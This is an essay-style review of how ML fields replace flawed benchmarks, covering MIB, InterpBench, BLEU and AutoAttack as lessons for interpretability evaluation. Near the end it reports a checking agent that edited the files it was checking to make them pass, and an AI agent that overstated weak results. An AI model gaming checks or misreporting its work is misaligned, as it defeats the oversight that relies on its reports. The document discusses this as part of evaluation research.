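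| Recommender systems | What users really chose | High, because every baseline needs tuning | Many | Authors still document baseline tuning poorly |
| Metric learning | Known classes of images | High, because every method needs retraining | Many | Shared software, mostly the same datasets |
| Coding | Tests that programmers can check | High, because experts must read code | Major AI companies and others | OpenAI dropped the test |
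| Circuit discovery | None for ordinary models | Moderate, on small models | Few | More faithfulness scores, the same tasks |
| Sparse autoencoders | Only on synthetic data | Moderate, about 12 GPU hours per SAE | Some | More baselines, and an audit of the standard suite |
| Fact editing | The new fact the edit should insert | Low for short answers | Many | A partial move to free writing |

Fact editing fits the pattern best. Researchers agree on what an edited model should answer, and the problem is how papers score its answers. So researchers could fix the test by changing the scoring rule, as they did in anomaly detection, and then see which methods had worked.

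Anomaly detection also suggests that bad tests survive more because researchers want to compare their results with earlier papers than because good tests take too much work. Anyone who has a detector's saved output can recompute its plain F1 in seconds, yet authors were still reporting adjusted scores five years after Kim and colleagues showed that random numbers could outscore real detectors. An author who drops the adjusted score can't compare results with the published tables, because those list only adjusted scores and, as Woods (2018) points out in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, researchers have no convenient way to recompute results across existing papers. A researcher who wants to leave out IOI faces the same pressure.

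In three of the four episodes, the critics used a baseline so simple that it should have lost: random alarms, recommendations from similar users, or a loss function from 2006. Interpretability researchers have also used such baselines, including shuffled networks, SAEs with frozen parts, and plain prompts. These comparisons can expose a faulty test even when the true mechanism is unknown, because if a method with no skill gets a high score, something is wrong with the test.

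The similarity to interpretability ends there. Once Musgrave and colleagues had equalised the conditions, they could measure how good each method was, because nobody disputes which photographs show the same species, and the answer doesn't depend on the metric. When a random or frozen baseline does well on an interpretability test, researchers learn that they should distrust the test, but not which method to prefer. In circuit discovery, the correct circuit can also change with the ablation.

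The fields also use their scores for different purposes. A shop wants its recommender system to make accurate predictions, and accuracy on held-out choices at least comes close to measuring that. An interpretability researcher wants a correct explanation, and even a perfect measure of behaviour could not fully establish whether an explanation is correct.

Training exposure, which helped discredit SWE-bench Verified, hardly affects most interpretability tests, because methods such as ACDC and EAP aren't trained on papers and so can't have memorized the IOI circuit. It does affect the newest use of the published circuits, which is to test AI agents, since both Claude and GPT-5 showed signs of knowing the answers. The lesson from coding benchmarks applies directly to these tests, and hand-found circuits are even harder to replace than coding problems because each new one takes researchers months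 of work.

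## Ways to replace an accepted standard

An author who drops the usual test can no longer compare results with those in earlier papers. In the earlier coordination example, that loss kept everyone on the worse test. Reformers can reduce this loss by getting many authors to switch at once. They can also make the old test less rewarding, for example by checking results independently. Machine learning researchers have tried both, with mixed success.

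### A shared benchmark for finding mechanisms

Mueller and colleagues released MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in 2025 to give the field lasting evaluation standards. It fixes almost the whole protocol: the tasks, the models, the altered prompt paired with each normal one, the ablation and the metrics. Researchers develop their methods on public data and upload the results to a website, which scores them on a private test set and posts the scores on a leaderboard. Researchers who switch to MIB can therefore compare their methods with others immediately.

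The benchmark has four main tasks:

- IOI.
- Adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, with the answer stated in the prompt.
- ARC, a set of school science questions divided into an easy and a hard part.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The abstract counts five models, probably because it includes a small transformer that the researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

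MIB has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components, and the evaluators build circuits of ten sizes from that ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They compute the faithfulness $f$ of each circuit $C_k$, where $k$ is the share of edges it contains, and summarise the resulting curve in two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

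Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics because earlier papers had used the word for two different goals. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuits behave like the full model, and is zero when they match it perfectly.

The two scores can rank the same methods differently. Suppose method A's circuits rise steadily to the full model's logit difference at 10% of the edges and stay there. Method B's circuits rise steadily to twice the model's logit difference at 10%, stay there until 50%, then fall steadily back to the model's level. B has the better CPR (1.65 against 0.95), but A has the better CMD (0.05 against 0.70).

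The table gives some of the published CMD scores, along with each method's AUC on the model with the known circuit. One version of EAP-IG averages the gradient over different inputs, and the other averages it over different activations. The information flow routes method looks for similar vectors and never intervenes on the model.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (AUC) |
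|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the inputs version of EAP-IG generally performs best. The last column is the only one in which anyone knows the right answer, and it doesn't support that ranking. In that column, the inputs version ties with information flow routes, which does badly everywhere else, and exact patching does worse than random. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single small model, and exact patching is so slow that the researchers had to run it on fewer examples.

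MIB always evaluates circuits with resample ablation. This removes the inconsistency that made earlier scores hard to compare, but it also favours methods that search with the same ablation. On CMD, EAP does much worse with mean ablation than with resample ablation, as Mueller and colleagues expected, but it recovers the known circuit slightly better with mean ablation.

In the causal variable track, researchers look for the place where a model stores one concept. They write down a simple algorithm, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one, and propose a location for one of its variables, such as the carry. To test this location, they run the model on "17+25=" but replace the activations there with those from "30+47=", which has nothing to carry. If the location holds the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

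Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in activation space from examples of these swaps, did best. SAE features did no better than the plain dimensions of the activations. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, DAS averaged 77% across the layers of Gemma-2, compared with 63% for plain dimensions and 51% for SAE features. No method convincingly found the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not have one, so a low score can mean either that the method is poor or that the guess about the algorithm is wrong.

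### What researchers did with it

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first organised test of MIB, a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them in the circuit track. Nikankin and colleagues dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and got especially good CMD scores. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the rankings of four methods and got the best CPR scores. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner, because the best method seemed to depend on the metric.

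The two scores also seem to come from different circuits. For any one set of circuits, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. Mondorf and colleagues' averaged method has a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so its CMD should be at least 1.43, but the reported value is 0.03. Researchers probably select edges differently for the two scores. A method that leads on both may therefore not have produced any single set of circuits that does well on both.

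In the causal variable track, the only team to enter added a non-linear step to DAS, which raised the average score for finding a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. But a higher score on this leaderboard doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of the model. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any feature, including ones that the model doesn't contain, and ask for further checks.

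Several papers adopted MIB in 2026, usually only in part. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD and only for Llama-3.1, where its method came first on three tasks and second on two. It copies the scores of rival methods from the MIB paper. This saves work, and it is much safer than copying scores in recommender systems research because the scores come from the same test. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, used MIB's two scores and its prompts for IOI and multiple choice, but two of their four models aren't in the benchmark.

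*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) covers all twelve combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately. Its method lost to a rival, MAttr, on CPR, mostly because MAttr's circuits overshot the full model. On CMD, which penalises overshooting, the new method won by a wide margin, with 1 − CMD summing to 9.1 over the twelve combinations, compared with 1.0 for MAttr. Readers might never have seen the overshoot if the paper had reported only one faithfulness score.

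### Is IOI still there for a good reason?

MIB keeps IOI, partly because so many people have studied it. This can reasonably be called continuity. Mueller and colleagues wrote 40,000 new sentences, put unfamiliar names and objects in the private test set, and ran the task on four models. The circuit track doesn't score methods against the 26 heads of the published circuit. Readers who know the old results can use IOI to judge whether the new scores make sense.

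The old protocol remains in other parts of MIB, though. The known circuit in the transformer is a simplified version of the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand. In the causal variable track, the IOI baselines search only four attention heads, which also come from that study. GPT-2 small gets at most 10% right on every other task in MIB, so the benchmark has to keep IOI if it keeps that model.

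Researchers give IOI more weight in practice than the design does. All three teams in the circuit track submitted results for IOI on GPT-2 small, but two covered only three of the eleven task-model combinations in the results table. Arad and colleagues caution that missing results could reflect limited computing resources before the deadline. *Slaying the Hydra* covered all eleven combinations, but it used IOI data on GPT-2 small to make its main design choice, which was how to score the examples its method trains on.

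Most of the leading methods now have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 on that combination, so it hardly separates them. IOI would still be useful for checking that a method works, but it makes less sense as part of the ranking.

### Models trained to contain a known circuit

InterpBench changes the reference answer instead of the metric. Gupta and colleagues made 85 of its 86 transformers from programs compiled with Tracr (the other contains the simplified IOI circuit). For a compiled program the procedure works like this:

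1. Build a new transformer with more attention heads than the program needs. Assign each head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer.
2. Run both models on one input, but replace the signal of an assigned component with its signal from a second input. Train the new model to give the same output as the compiled one.
3. Do the same with a component that has no role in the circuit. Train the new model to give its normal output anyway.
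4. Also train the new model to give the right answer when nothing has been replaced.

Suppose the program counts how often "x" appears, and the first input has two while the second has five. If the researchers run the new model on the first input but replace the signal of the head that is supposed to hold the count with its signal from the second, the model should output 5. Replacing the signal of an unassigned head should leave the output at 2.

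Step 3 is new. An earlier technique trained only the assigned components, and Gupta and colleagues found that other components then often affected the output too. With the extra step, components outside the circuit had little effect under resample or mean ablation, but some did matter under zero ablation. The researchers say this could mean the circuits aren't entirely true, although it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

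The models resemble ordinarily trained transformers in some respects. In the example shown, the weights have a similar distribution. ACDC's results on ordinary transformers are also closer to its results on these models than to its results on compiled ones. But the models are tiny (the IOI model has six layers with four heads each), and each does only one task, while a real language model does thousands of things with the same components.

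Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components ($p \approx 0.0004$), with the higher AUC in about 74% of random pairings of their results. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. This seems to answer the question that the hand-found circuits had left open.

The answer may hold only for these models. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right result. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients, so the way the models were made could have put those methods at a disadvantage. This also weakens the researchers' claim that a method which fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on large language models. A method could fail on InterpBench because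 the gradients are unusually small, yet work well on models with larger gradients.

Known circuits are probably more useful for testing evaluation methods. Geng and colleagues used ten models with known circuits to show that faithfulness scores can misrank circuits, and Chanin's audit of SAEBench did something similar with artificial features. Other benchmarks also build on InterpBench. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses it to test whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's components do, a skill that MIB doesn't measure.

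### BLEU and the yearly contest between metrics

Machine translation researchers have tried to replace their standard score for much longer. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It compares a computer's translation with a human one by counting shared sequences of words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the $n$-word sequences in the computer's translation that also occur in the human one, and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the human translation is "The committee did not approve the new budget on Tuesday". A system that produces the same sentence without "not" has $p_1 = 1$, $p_2 = 7/8$, $p_3 = 5/7$, $p_4 = 3/6$ and a BP of 0.89, so it scores 67 out of 100. Another system writes "On Tuesday the panel rejected the new budget", which is correct but scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence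 with the human version. Researchers normally compute BLEU over thousands of sentences, which reduces the effect of such cases, but translations still score higher when their wording matches the human version.

Since 2008 the annual WMT conference has held a contest for translation metrics. People rate the output of that year's translation systems, and the organisers measure how well each metric agrees with the ratings. The standard metric is therefore retested every year on new systems and new ratings. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) again found that BLEU agreed poorly with human ratings, and its subtitle included the words "Stop Using BLEU". It recommended neural metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings.

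BLEU scores can fall even when translations improve. *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* describes a 2022 study by Freitag and others that tuned translation systems to score well on a neural metric. People judged the resulting translations to be significantly better, but their BLEU score fell by 8.9 points.

Machine translation researchers mostly kept using BLEU after alternatives were available. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that a growing share relied on BLEU alone, although researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better. It also found that researchers increasingly copied scores from earlier papers without checking that they were comparable. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) examined 345 more recent papers and found BLEU in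 98.8% of them and COMET, the most popular neural metric, in 10.4%.

The WMT contest rewarded people for designing better metrics, but it didn't change the incentives of the people who used them. Researchers with a new translation system still had to compare it with earlier systems' BLEU scores. Anyone who wanted to stop using BLEU also had to guess which of the 108 alternatives others would adopt.

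An interpretability version of the contest would have the further problem of finding a substitute for the human ratings. Models with known circuits are the obvious candidate, but there are doubts about how natural they are.

### Stronger attacks as the default

Adversarial robustness researchers changed their standard test much faster. An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack. They used to choose and tune the attacks on their own defences, and a weak attack makes a defence look strong. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and broke six completely and one partly.

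Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four different attacks and has no settings for the author to tune. An image counts as robust only if the classifier survives all four:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a}\;\mathbb{1}\left[\text{classifier is right on image } i \text{ after attack } a\right]$$

If a classifier gets 60% right after the first attack and 55% after the second, its accuracy against both together is at most 55%, and could be as low as 15% if the attacks succeed on different images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

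RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, followed in October 2020 and had evaluated more than 120 models by the next year. Its software library gave access to over 80 of them. AutoAttack soon became routine in papers on robust classifiers. It took little work to run, and the leaderboard replaced the comparison figures that authors would have lost by dropping the old test.

The new standard also has weaknesses. Researchers can design a defence that happens to resist its four known attacks, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks made for a specific defence. It excludes some defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably, such as randomised ones. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 why custom attacks still matter by breaking 13 published defences whose authors had already tried such attacks.

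When an AutoAttack attack succeeds, anyone can verify it by looking at the altered image and seeing that the classifier got it wrong. A stronger attack can only bring the measured robustness closer to the truth, so nobody could reasonably prefer the older, higher number. Interpretability researchers lack this advantage, because when a circuit's faithfulness falls under a different ablation, its author can reply that the new ablation measures something different.

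Some interpretability checks can reveal a problem, though passing them doesn't show that a method is sound. If a method finds a convincing circuit in a network with shuffled weights, something is wrong, regardless of which ablation one prefers. Something is also wrong if an SAE score is just as high for an SAE with random parts. If someone bundled such checks into one program with no settings, authors would have little excuse for leaving them out.

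### Reporting rules and retired datasets

The mildest reform is to report the old and new scores side by side, as some authors already do in anomaly detection and fact editing. The risk is that researchers never stop using the old score, because readers look for the score they know and authors keep tuning their methods to improve it.

A rule can also keep an existing score but specify how authors must compute it. In 2018 Matt Post showed that differences between common ways of preparing the text could shift a BLEU score by up to 1.8 points, and he released a tool called SacreBLEU to standardise the preparation. Yet of the 345 papers in the 2024 count, only ten stated how they had combined scores across sentences.

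Checklists have a somewhat better record. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the share of accepted papers with a link to code rose from about 50% to nearly 75% in a year. The checklist may not explain the whole increase, because the conference had also begun to encourage authors to submit code. A link is easy to provide, and it doesn't show that the code runs or that the experiment was a good one.

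Withdrawing a dataset doesn't reliably end its use. In 2020 MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, which had offensive labels. But CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset drawn from the same images, stayed in use and is the main test on RobustBench. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found in 2021 that researchers had kept using two withdrawn collections of people's images through copies and derived versions. Ethical objections led to these withdrawals, and a dataset that is merely a poor test would probably be even harder to remove. Nobody could withdraw IOI, because anyone can write its sentences.

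### Certifying findings and rerunning the code

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want outsiders to be able to certify interpretability findings. They start from two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn the same mathematical operations. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them impossible to compare directly. A hospital or regulator that had read only one of the first two studies could not have known this.

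One proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticism at any time after publication. The second is a set of short guidelines for auditors, which the community would base on practices that work, such as running every method on a random model. The third is a system that would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that when someone finds a flaw in a study, researchers can see which other claims relied on that study.

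The tracking system is the part most relevant to inherited tests. If it had existed in 2023, each later paper that used the hand-found circuits could have included the warning about them. The platform would also give researchers a place to publish small checks that rarely make a paper on their own. But researchers would need a reason to spend time there, and Lan and colleagues admit that it won't be much use without active participation. So far it is a proposal with no results. Its backers say that nobody should trust such a system until people have tested it, and that passing an audit shouldn't count as proof of quality. Barez and colleagues have since proposed their own evaluation framework with five dimensions, so authors may again have several new standards to choose from.

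There is some evidence for automatic checks. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reads an interpretability paper, runs its code and fills in a checklist. They tested it on 30 pieces of research. AI agents produced 20 of these, including ten replications of known results, and people wrote the other ten.

Of the 30 cases, 28 failed at least one reproducibility item and 24 had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the results. In one replication of the IOI study, an AI agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the expected circuit, although that circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. In another case, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the code used only the first 20 examples, and the correlation on the full data was 0.72. The human reviewer missed this discrepancy.

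Human reviewers found 87 failures. The checking agent found 67 of them and 51 others. The agent took less than half an hour for most AI-written projects and about an hour for those written by people, while human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours. On reproducibility, the agent, which could run the code, agreed with the reviewers 81% of the time, compared with 26% for a version that could read only the final report.

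The 51 extra failures should be treated with some caution. The agent checked everything three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, so it had more chances to find a failure than a human reviewer did. Three of the paper's authors did all the human reviewing, one person per project. They also rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5. In early trials the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

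If journals and conferences adopted such checks, authors would have a strong reason to publish working code but no new reason to question the test. A paper could pass every item by scoring a method against the hand-found circuits, reporting the result honestly and supplying working code. Bai and colleagues themselves describe the published circuits behind their replication tasks as "ground-truth circuits".

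### Should a young field have fixed benchmarks?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability is ready for standards. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argue that the field doesn't yet know which quantities are worth measuring. Researchers still disagree about whether a model has "features". In a mature science, an experiment can decide between two well-understood theories with a single number, but when a field is young, the right theory may not have occurred to anyone, and a single number is unlikely to suggest it.

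They are especially critical of papers that define a metric, claim it represents an interesting property and then measure it carefully. The weak point of such papers is whether the metric tracks the property, and rigorous-looking error bars don't address that. In their own work, a change to how they trained SAEs looked promising on summary statistics, and they discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

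Olah and Jermyn would rather rely on what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Robert Hooke, for example, didn't need statistics to show that he had seen cells under a microscope. Olah and Jermyn accept that researchers can very easily fool themselves this way, citing saliency maps. They don't argue against measurement, but they want researchers to treat metrics sceptically at first and to keep going back to the raw observations.

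Potts, the AxBench co-author, replied in 2026 that a field without benchmarks is harder for outsiders to enter. If an unusual idea does well on a test that everyone respects, people have to take it seriously. Without such a test, attention goes to fashionable ideas and well-known groups. Potts said that Anthropic's ideas get a great deal of attention anyway, while most others are noticed only when they do well on a benchmark. Potts, who began in linguistics, offered that field as a warning, since Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program has been a "program" for more than 30 years without becoming a theory.

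Potts shares the worry that benchmarks encourage small improvements to old ideas. But avoiding official benchmarks doesn't prevent this, since IOI became a standard without anyone designing it as one. If researchers put off choosing their tests, they may end up using inherited ones. With a deliberate benchmark, they can at least ask its designers to defend it, and MIB does explain why it kept IOI.

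Olah and Jermyn have the better argument about what a high score means. MIB's own results show that methods can lead on faithfulness but do much less well on the only known circuit. Potts proposes making benchmarks cheap and replacing them often. A small team built AxBench in a few months on very little money, and Potts thinks a company like Anthropic could afford a new version every week. At that pace, no test would last long enough to become a habit, but authors would have few earlier scores to compare with their own.
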